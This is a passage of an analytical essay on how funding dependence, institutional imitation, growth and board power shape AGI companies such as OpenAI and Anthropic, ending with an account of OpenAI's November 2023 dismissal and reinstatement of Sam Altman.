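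Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. In a 2019 email that later became public, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he was very worried about how far the company had fallen behind Google in AI. OpenAI used this dependence to loosen the arrangement. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power for a right of first refusal over new capacity. In October 2025 it gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

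To pay for other suppliers, however, OpenAI needed other investors, and they wanted the cap removed. It was already being loosened. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years and multiply it by about a hundred in 25. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI wrote that investors, at the scale it now required, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion, which it could reduce to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The cap was removed in October 2025.

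Altman gave staff a different justification in May 2025. He said the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Competition does make a monopolist's windfall less likely. But investors made billions of dollars conditional on removing the caps, which they would hardly have done if they expected nobody to reach them. Later investors had lower caps than the first ones, so theirs might have mattered even if OpenAI did only fairly well.

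The episode closely fits the argument from capital, because suppliers of an essential resource attached a condition to it and the organisation gave up part of the nonprofit's claim to get it. But OpenAI's leaders were hardly reluctant. Emails from 2017 show them discussing a for-profit company before any outside investor could have demanded one. The investors' influence also had limits. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors still provided the money, so they insisted on the profits but compromised on control. The episode is good evidence that dependence changed who will benefit financially from OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about how carefully OpenAI builds its models.

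### Amoral drift

Investors may not defend a mission even if they believe in it. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales model an "amoral drift" in which shareholders who each care about a harm still sell to a bidder who doesn't care about it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders, each with $100,000 of shares, and stays out of a profitable but harmful line of business. A bidder who would enter that business offers each shareholder $110,000 for their shares. Each shareholder would give up $20,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were theirs alone.

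Shareholders would vote against entering the business if they were given the choice. A single vote matters only when the others are tied, and the shareholder is then choosing between gaining $10,000 and preventing a harm that they would pay $20,000 to avoid.

A takeover bid asks them something else, which is whether to sell their own shares. Say that a shareholder sees a 1% chance that their choice will settle the outcome, and otherwise expects the bid to succeed. Refusing costs $10,000. In return, it prevents the harm one time in a hundred, which is worth 1% of $20,000, or $200. The shareholder sells, and so do all the others. Each of them ends up $10,000 richer and with a harm that they would have paid twice as much to prevent. (The example assumes that people who hold out keep shares worth only $100,000, because the new owner can squeeze them out. If they could share in the higher profits,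 they would have a selfish reason to refuse.)

In general, a shareholder sells unless the value they place on preventing the harm, multiplied by the chance that their choice decides the outcome, is greater than their gain from selling. Hart and Zingales want companies to let shareholders vote on such policies, because a vote makes people choose as if their choice decided the outcome.

The model assumes that many small shareholders can sell control of the company. They cannot do so at OpenAI, where the nonprofit holds the decisive votes, or at Anthropic, where the founders and trustees do. For a single decision-maker p is 1, so one who cares more about the mission than the price will refuse to sell. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the board rejected it. The rejection is consistent with the model, but the directors also had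 many other reasons to refuse, since Musk was a competitor who was suing them.

The model also assumes that the harm falls on other people and that everyone can foresee it. Both assumptions may be false for AGI, because a bad enough outcome would hurt the shareholders too, and people disagree about which owner would be more dangerous. With a 1% chance of being decisive, our shareholder would refuse to sell only if preventing the harm were worth more than $1 million to them. Someone who feared for their own life might well meet that threshold, so amoral drift should be weaker where the danger is catastrophic and people believe in it.

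An AGI organisation protected from a hostile takeover is still exposed to pressure from investors when it raises money. In OpenAI's 2024 funding round, an investor who admired the cap on investors' returns had little reason to insist on keeping it, because the other investors wanted it removed and one investor's refusal would probably have changed nothing.

### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, and it has raised far more than anyone imagined when OpenAI wrote its cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total before the stock market listing at $141 billion, of which $131 billion was still on hand. The public sale and the private sale to technology companies added about $118 billion, for a total of about $259 billion. (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) has a lower figure for the public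 sale, $81.3 billion instead of $91.6 billion, presumably because it leaves out extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.)

The business itself is close to breaking even. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives results from the October 2026 prospectus and its first amendment a week later. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates the share of revenue spent on compute. The first row of the table is the half-year figures minus those for the second quarter.

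| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | About 70 cents |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | 48 cents |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | 58 cents |

Over the nine months, Anthropic therefore had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion, but $94 billion of this was an accounting charge, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge arose mainly because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable, so it reflects Anthropic's success more than its costs.

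The compute commitments are harder to pin down, because reports count different things. The figure of $417 billion, from Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, covers future leases for compute and infrastructure. The figure of roughly $800 billion is Mowshowitz's total for compute commitments of all kinds. It is close to the sum of three amounts that Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, takes from the prospectus:

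- $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases at the end of June
- $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not yet begun
- about $245 billion of further obligations that it took on after June

These add up to $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the true total at that point was probably somewhat lower. The $417 billion is larger than the June figure for leases, which suggests it includes some leases signed later.

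Anthropic then published its own total for purchase commitments and leases, which was $895.4 billion in the first amendment and rose to $900.9 billion in another on 10 November. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $451.6 billion of this falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Cape Fear Advisors point out that about $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion is not certain, because it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes from contracts with termination rights.

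Amazon and Google are again both suppliers and shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). Amazon's share would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its remaining notes. Its cheapest notes convert at about $2.09 a share, while the public paid $83. That is a gain of about 40 times in roughly three years, which is still below OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns.

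### Non-voting shares, several suppliers and strong revenue

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it has taken this money without giving its backers much power. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no ordinary votes and generally gain them only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires the shares. Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers, and it now receives more money from customers than it raised from investors in most earlier years.

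Denying votes to Amazon and Google is Anthropic's weakest protection against their influence. It stops them from electing directors or voting for a sale, but in Pfeffer and Salancik's theory a supplier's power comes from being able to withhold something. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board either. Suppliers can also release money in stages. In June, Nolan (2026) reported that $30 billion of the $40 billion Google had pledged to Anthropic in April depended on milestones. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon has offered a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers compute. Such a facility rewards Anthropic for building quickly, even if nobody at Amazon has a view on its mission.

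Having several suppliers is a better defence. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, made by or for Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single one of these companies could easily shut it down. It is also leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated data centres, which reduces its reliance on the cloud companies but increases its reliance on landlords, lenders and power companies, some of them under 20-year contracts. Once signed, these contracts make it much harder for the suppliers to change their terms, but also harder for Anthropic to leave.

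When demand exceeds its long-term supply of compute, Anthropic rents more at short notice and at a higher price. One supplier is SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. Either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. If that is right, ending the agreements would also hurt SpaceX badly, which makes the short notice period less alarming.

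Strong revenue is the most serious part of the reply, because a company that can pay its own bills does not have to accept an investor's conditions. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). But it gained much of its access to capital by promising growth. The research group Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and found that lenders had arranged much of it against future sales, before revenue took off. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's bills are largely fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Amodei has described planning for a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that the company could still pay its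 bills if demand disappointed.

Revenue and long contracts shift Anthropic's dependence from a few investors to many customers. No single customer can dictate terms, but together they reward Anthropic for having a better model than its competitors, sooner and at a lower price. This pressure may be harder to resist than a demand from Amazon, because it doesn't come from any one party that Anthropic could refuse.

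If Anthropic held back its next models for a year on safety grounds and its revenue stayed at $81 billion, it would have about $10 billion left for staff and everything else after paying the $70.7 billion due on its commitments in the year to September 2027. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It has since raised about $118 billion more, so it could afford the delay, provided that customers did not leave for newer models elsewhere. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, however, the scheduled payments average about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by almost half just to cover compute, which would make a long delay much harder to choose.

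## Why growing organisations come to resemble one another

Dependence on money helps explain why AGI organisations chase revenue, but it explains less well why they end up with similar legal forms, policy documents and directors, some of which no investor asked for. The best-known account of such resemblance is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), by the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see colourfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. The article argues that organisations conform in much the same way.

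Institutional isomorphism is the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike because of rules, imitation and shared professional norms. A field includes suppliers, customers and regulators as well as competitors. Competition can also make firms alike, since the ones that work badly go out of business. DiMaggio and Powell focused instead on how organisations adopt whatever outsiders regard as proper, whether or not it works better, because looking proper brings support.

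Adopting ordinary corporate forms may serve an AGI organisation's mission if those forms are the best way to run a large company. But if their main benefit is acceptance, the organisation may be giving up something distinctive to look normal.

### Securities law and the EU AI Act

Coercive isomorphism comes from laws, cultural expectations and the demands of organisations that a company depends on. SoftBank's insistence that OpenAI restructure was coercive in this sense, so the theory overlaps with resource dependence. But a law can make companies alike even when nobody threatens to withhold resources.

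US securities law prescribes what a company must tell investors and makes it liable for misleading them, so lawyers prefer wording that caused no trouble in earlier listings. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. The prospectus mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly, and mostly treated the problem of making AI do what people intend as routine engineering. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, though some of this may just reflect how prospectuses are usually written. The description investors got was still tamer than those the founders have given elsewhere.

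After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its quarterly results, and Nasdaq requires it to have an independent audit committee. Meeting these requirements takes accountants, compliance staff and written procedures, so securities law makes a company more bureaucratic as well as more conventional.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Makers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Most of the leading companies chose to comply through a code of practice, under which they write a safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These four companies have very different owners and legal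 duties, but they now prepare the same kinds of document for the same office in Brussels.

None of this is mission drift in itself. An audit committee doesn't change what a company is for, and a duty to report accidents probably moves the company towards a safety mission.

### Copied structures and safety frameworks

When managers don't know what will work, they tend to copy other organisations, a process DiMaggio and Powell called mimetic isomorphism. They may copy whoever is largest or most successful, whatever most others do, or whatever seems to have turned out well. AGI organisations are obvious candidates for this, since nobody has experience of running a company that has built AGI.

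OpenAI's choice of legal form is a good example. When Altman told staff in May 2025 that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, the letter described this as the standard structure for other AGI laboratories and named Anthropic and xAI. But xAI had quietly given up its benefit status a year earlier, as the Future of Life Institute later recorded. OpenAI was following a standard that had already lost one of its two examples. (Altman was also defending a change that investors wanted, so the appeal to other companies may have been more of a justification than a reason.)

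Founders copy share structures too. Anthropic's founder share is a kind of arrangement that Google and Facebook made respectable in Silicon Valley. Google had borrowed the idea from newspapers. In their 2004 letter to investors, its founders pointed to the companies behind the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, whose owning families had kept control through special shares. The argument was that this protected serious journalism from the stock market. Such shares then became a standard way for technology founders to keep control, whether or not they had a similar public purpose to protect.

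Safety frameworks, in which companies set out the tests and safeguards a model needs, spread quickly. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month sixteen companies, including xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. The practice began as imitation and became coercion in 2025, when California wrote it into law.

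Imitation is hard to prove here, because the companies faced the same problem and took some of their advice from the same people. Copying can also serve a mission. Anthropic has long said that it hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt its safety practices to avoid looking worse, and that plan depends on mimetic isomorphism.

The danger is that rivals copy the document without adopting the practice, which sociologists call decoupling. *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, a review by Eva Boxenbaum and Stefan Jonsson, traces the idea to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations often adopt a formal structure for appearances and keep it separate from their daily work. Companies can therefore look more alike on paper than they are, as when one adopts conventional forms but keeps an unusual mission.

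### Bankers, finance chiefs and lawyers

Professions make organisations alike through what DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressures. People who trained in the same schools and move in the same circles have similar ideas of how to do a job properly, and carry those ideas from one employer to the next.

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives to its boards. David Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Robin Vince runs BNY, a custody bank more than 240 years old. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, calls the appointments the clearest sign in OpenAI's governance so far that it is preparing for a stock market listing. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said Vélez and Vince's experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

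Vélez and Vince joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Directors who understand public investors are useful to a listed company, but it is less clear what two bankers add to a charity meant to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, unless one thinks the charity's main task is now to supervise a large business. Outsiders don't know how the two will vote when money and mission conflict, and a banker may turn out to be stubborn about risk.

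These organisations recruit leaders from the same pool of finance and technology executives. Within a few weeks of each other in 2024, OpenAI hired a finance chief who had worked at Goldman Sachs and Anthropic hired one who had worked at the private equity firm Blackstone. Anthropic's trustees appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to its board in 2025, and in February 2026 the company added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. They also use some of the same law firms as older technology companies. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had engaged Wilson Sonsini, which advised Google on its 2004 listing, to prepare for a listing of its own.

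These appointments result at least partly from earlier decisions. OpenAI wanted to go public, so it looked for people who knew about stock market listings. But people hired to carry out one decision are often still there when the next one is made, and someone who has spent thirty years in finance will probably see different options from someone who joined to study AI safety.

### How strong the effect is

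Examples like these are easy to collect, and a theory with three mechanisms can explain almost any resemblance. Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander therefore pooled statistical tests of the theory. *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (2007), a first version of their analysis, combined 234 results from 51 studies. The average correlation between pressure to conform and actual similarity was 0.07 for coercive pressure, 0.09 for mimetic and 0.10 for normative. A correlation of 0.10 means the pressure accounts for about 1% of the variation in similarity.

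The evidence was most consistent for imitation. The effect of coercive and normative pressure varied so much between settings that it may be absent in some. The effect was also weaker for private organisations than for public ones, and weaker in the United States than elsewhere, so one would not expect it to be strongest in American technology companies. Studies that followed organisations over time found smaller effects than studies of a single point in time. More recent studies found larger effects, which Heugens and Lander suspected was because journals had become less willing to publish results that failed to support an established theory.

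*Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009) concluded that social structure has a weak influence on what organisations do. It also found that organisations which conform do better in substance as well as in reputation, whereas an earlier version of the paper had found clear gains only in reputation. This second result counts against the view that conformity is empty ritual. If conventional forms improve performance, a mission-driven organisation has a good reason to adopt them, though performance here meant things like costs and share prices, not progress on a public purpose.

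Small average effects make it unlikely that isomorphism alone turns AGI organisations into ordinary corporations, though they don't rule out a large effect in a particular field. Beckert (2010) thinks the 1983 article was so influential that sociologists gave convergence too much weight, while scholars elsewhere were documenting institutions that stayed different or grew further apart. AGI organisations have both converged and diverged. OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's legal form at about the time xAI moved away from it.

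### What size does on its own

An organisation would still change as it grew even if nobody regulated or copied it. The German sociologist Max Weber described the result, bureaucracy, in *Economy and Society* (1922). A bureaucracy divides work into fixed areas of responsibility, arranges offices in a hierarchy, and runs on general rules and written files. Its officials are full-time career specialists. Weber thought this form spread because it was faster, more precise and more predictable than the alternatives. Whoever controls a bureaucracy can also use it for any purpose.

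Arithmetic explains part of the change. A hundred people form 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, so most of them can know one another, but 4,500 people form about ten million. If every manager has ten direct reports, a company of 100 needs two levels below the chief executive, one of 770 needs three and one of 4,500 needs four.

Bad news can stop at any level of management. Suppose each manager passes on a worrying fact seven times out of ten. In the company of 100, a concern from the bottom goes through one manager and has a 70% chance of reaching the top. In the company of 4,500, it goes through three managers and has a 34% chance. Real organisations have shortcuts, such as a chief executive who reads staff messages, but these also get harder to use as numbers rise.

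OpenAI and Anthropic have passed through these sizes very quickly. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. Its 2026 figure comes from Fortune (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of the year. Anthropic's figures are round numbers that Amodei gave in interviews.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
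|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | About 770 | About 300 |
| Late 2024 | More than 1,500 | About 950 |
| Early 2026 | About 4,500 | About 2,500 |

Even if nobody had left, at most 17% of OpenAI's staff in early 2026 and 12% of Anthropic's would have been there two years earlier. Most employees therefore never knew the organisation when it was smaller. People who joined OpenAI in 2016 turned down better-paid jobs elsewhere, but by 2025 its jobs were among the best paid in the industry. Many of the later recruits surely care about the mission, but the job no longer selects so strongly for people who do. The mix of jobs is also changing. OpenAI's plans for 2026 included many more people in sales, law, policy and international operations.

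Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that it had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in that time, so someone who had been there a year was among the longest-serving 30% of staff. He wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", from reporting lines to hiring. But by his account OpenAI had not yet become bureaucratic, because good ideas came from below, teams formed without permission and plans changed overnight.

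Amodei gave a clear version of Weber's problem in a podcast interview in November 2024. He said that a hundred capable people who share an aim can trust one another. If a company adds hundreds of recruits who don't share that aim, it needs processes and guardrails to replace the trust, and its leaders spend their time settling internal politics. He said Anthropic had slowed its hiring for this reason as it neared 1,000 people. The company's headcount then more than doubled in about fifteen months. Mrinank Sharma, who led one of its safety research teams and resigned in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he gave no specific examples.

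### Careers inside a large company

Robert Jackall's *Moral Mazes* (1988) is the classic study of how a career in a large company affects people's judgement. Jackall, an American sociologist, interviewed managers at a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm in the early 1980s, after dozens of other companies had refused to let him in.

The managers believed that beyond a certain level hard work and competence no longer decided who rose. They thought success depended on a manager's boss, on that boss's patron and on seeming comfortable to work with. A former vice president told Jackall that "what is right in the corporation is what the guy above you wants". Bosses left the details of a problem to their subordinates and took the credit themselves. They also moved on every few years, so the blame for a bad decision usually fell on whoever held the post when it went wrong.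 At the chemical company, senior managers kept postponing an expensive repair to a plant that made coke, until the plant failed and cost many times as much as the repair would have.

In Jackall's account, nobody sets out to abandon the organisation's purpose, but raising an awkward problem harms a manager's career immediately, while keeping quiet may never harm it. His managers got ahead by reading people, whereas Merton's officials followed rules even when the rules no longer made sense. Keeping quiet about problems would be especially harmful in AI safety, where an ignored warning might take years to prove right and researchers change employers every year or two.

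But Jackall studied old industrial firms during a recession, when managers feared for their jobs. AI researchers in 2026 can find another job within days, which ought to make them braver. He didn't compare these firms with companies that had avoided the problem, and managers who agree to talk to a sociologist may be the disillusioned ones. No one has done comparable fieldwork inside an AGI organisation, so his book can suggest what to look for there but can't show that it exists.

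### Founding imprint

Size and imitation do not make all old organisations alike. Arthur Stinchcombe, an American sociologist, argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organisations take their shape from the period in which they were founded, and that many keep it. He showed that, many decades later, industries dating from before the rise of office administration still employed fewer clerks and professionals than industries founded afterwards. Founders use the methods available at the time, and these survive through habit or vested interests, or because they still work.

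James Baron, Diane Burton and Michael Hannan tested the idea on individual companies. In 1994 they began following young technology firms in Silicon Valley, and *The Road Taken* (1996) reported on the first hundred. The firms were mostly under ten years old and had at least ten employees. The researchers asked founders what kind of organisation they had originally wanted, and asked the current chief executives what kind they wanted now. They sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm, how it chose them and how it controlled their work. The counts in the table cover 156 firms and come from a later paper, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006).

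| Model | What it relies on | Founders | Chief executives when interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work, hiring for skills, control by peers | 49 | 37 |
| Star | Interesting work, hiring for potential, professional autonomy | 13 | 7 |
| Commitment | Emotional ties, hiring for fit, control by peers | 11 | 10 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work, hiring for skills, formal rules | 8 | 26 |
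| Autocracy | Pay, hiring for skills, direct supervision | 5 | 5 |
| None of these | Other combinations | 70 | 71 |

The number of bureaucracies more than tripled, much as Weber would have expected, but five in six firms had not become bureaucracies. Sixty percent of the firms were still in the category their founder had chosen, and none of the eleven that started on the commitment model had turned into a bureaucracy.

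Among 154 firms, of which 28 later failed, those that had changed their employment model failed at roughly three times the rate of the others. Bringing in a chief executive from outside made no appreciable difference to survival, so the higher failure rate came from changing the terms on which people worked. Changing the model did not affect a firm's chances of going public. But among the 42 firms that did, the market value of those that had changed only the model grew about 5% a month more slowly. Hannan and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a nearly sixfold gap after three years. That is hard to believe as a general rule, and the estimate comes from very few firms during the dot-com boom and crash.

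Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, had already found a likely reason for the damage. The 101 firms with staff turnover figures lost an average of 13% of their employees a year. Turnover was higher in firms that had changed their model, particularly those that had moved towards bureaucracy from a model other than engineering, and the employees who left tended to be the longest-serving. The paper's regression predicts the square root of turnover. Converted back, its results give annual turnover of about 7% for a firm that kept its model and 21% for one that changed it completely. The paper puts this 14-point difference at about 4 points, which looks like an arithmetic slip.

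Cause and effect are uncertain. The researchers did not know when a firm had changed its model, so heavy turnover may have prompted the change instead of following it. Trouble might also cause a firm both to reorganise and to fail. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), for example, Hannan said that firms in a financial squeeze sometimes moved to tighter control under pressure from investors. The result held, however, when Hannan and colleagues controlled for revenue, industry and venture capital.

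The firms in the turnover study were also small. Half of the annual observations are of firms with about 40 employees or fewer, and the largest firm had about 1,700, so the study provides little evidence about a company of OpenAI's size. Hannan thought that bureaucratic models work better as a company grows, and that the danger was in switching to one from a star or commitment model. A growing company may have to either keep a model that no longer suits its size or make a change that drives out the people who built the company.

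A public mission differs from a founder's model of employment, but where people take a job because of the mission, it is part of their bargain with their employer, and changing it should have similar effects. The departures at OpenAI fit this. The group that left to found Anthropic was made up largely of senior people who disagreed with OpenAI's direction, and many more of OpenAI's early researchers left in 2024. The Stanford study's most important implication here may be that when long-serving employees leave over a change, the people who remain are those who mind it least, so the next change meets less resistance.

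### Whether legal structure changes conduct

If founding choices last, the legal structure that founders choose should visibly affect how their organisation behaves. Lévesque tested this by comparing the legal structures and then the practices of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three companies have different legal forms, and OpenAI's has also changed over time, but Lévesque concluded that they "ultimately converge towards for-profit goals". The explanation is again the argument from capital.

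The comparison is useful because Google, which never had a special structure, serves as a control. If structure mattered a great deal, OpenAI and Anthropic should differ greatly from Google. But three cases are too few to support such a general conclusion, and these three are a biased sample. They are leading companies, and a company becomes a leader in this industry by raising huge sums. An organisation whose structure really made it put the mission before growth would probably have fallen behind and been left out of the comparison.

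Companies can change in the same direction but to different degrees. All three might favour money when it conflicts with the mission, but one might do so half as often as the others. OpenAI's changes of form are weak evidence about the effect of form, because its products, size and competitors changed over the same years. Lévesque is also more careful at one point, writing that it is "unclear" whether any of the companies has the right incentives to put its mission first when that would hurt it financially. This is easier to defend than the claim that companies always put money first.

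The Future of Life Institute's comparisons seem at first to be evidence against this resemblance. In its summer 2025 index, outside reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The index's notes on company structure describe the top two, Anthropic and OpenAI, as having an "uncommon governance structure", and list Google DeepMind and Meta simply as for-profit (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

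However, those notes were part of what the reviewers based their grades on, so a company with an unusual structure may have scored higher partly for having one. Google DeepMind was also much closer to OpenAI than to Meta, although it has the same kind of legal form as Meta. That suggests that something else matters more, perhaps the convictions of the people who founded the laboratory or the researchers it attracts. (The institute is not quite a neutral party. It campaigns on AI risk, and one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.)

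Both comparisons mostly capture routine conduct, such as publishing policies, testing models and raising money. The special structures exist mainly for the rare occasions when a board or group of trustees has to stop something that management and investors want. A structure could make no difference for years and then prove decisive, or fail when someone finally uses it. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, judges OpenAI and Anthropic by this standard. It takes the OpenAI board's failure to keep Altman out in 2023 as a sign that the company may already have drifted a long way despite its novel structure, and it does not reach a verdict on Anthropic.

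## Legal power without practical power: OpenAI's board in November 2023

Formal control is the legal right to make a decision, and effective control is the ability to get people to comply with it. The two usually go together, because people expect a court to back whoever holds the legal right and so don't bother to resist. But while a court can make an organisation recognise its new chief executive, it can't make the staff keep working for that person.

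In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within five days, although no court, regulator or shareholder had overruled it. The dismissal is the clearest case so far of a board at a leading AGI organisation using its strongest legal power against the organisation's leader.

### The dismissal and the return

The nonprofit's board had legal authority over all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary. Of its six members, Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They held no equity in OpenAI, and investors could not vote them out.

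Sutskever later testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, leaving a board of six. Dismissing Altman required four votes, so the three independent directors could do it if Sutskever joined them. At their request, he wrote a 52-page memo. Piedmont Exedra reports that it accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

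According to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026), the four directors signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman lost the chairmanship and soon resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had known nothing in advance and thought it was "amateur city", Courthouse News reports.

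Over the weekend the directors talked to Altman about coming back. According to Sutskever, they also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, but practical obstacles quickly ruled it out. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, who had co-founded the video site Twitch. Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else at OpenAI who wanted one.

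In a letter that reached the board on Monday, staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported that more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed. The total reached 747 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, after apologising online for his part in the dismissal.

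That left three of the four remaining directors, still a majority, holding out, and they were reportedly ready to find out whether the staff would really quit. They gave way late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

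The old board did get concessions in return: Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review was complete, along with three new directors. Nadella had suggested one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and had objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinions and that the board could have ignored them.

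### Why the board lost

The directors appointed Shear even though investors and Microsoft were already pushing for Altman's return over the weekend. They gave in only after nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because of this threat, since otherwise "the company would be destroyed", CTech reports.

Microsoft's offer let the staff leave together, whereas an engineer who resigns alone in protest gives up a job and changes very little. Microsoft had the chips and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the team could have resumed much of its work there. Staff had other offers, including one from Marc Benioff of Salesforce to match any OpenAI researcher's salary, but people who took such offers would have been split among different companies.

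The difference mattered because these directors did not think OpenAI had to survive in all circumstances. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission, and Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want Altman's "hand on agi". The threat of collapse alone was therefore unlikely to sway them. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, however, the same researchers would have gone on building the same technology under Altman with no nonprofit overseeing them, while the directors kept full legal control of an organisation with as few as 23 employees. This is probably why they gave way, though it is an inference from their position and not something they have all said.

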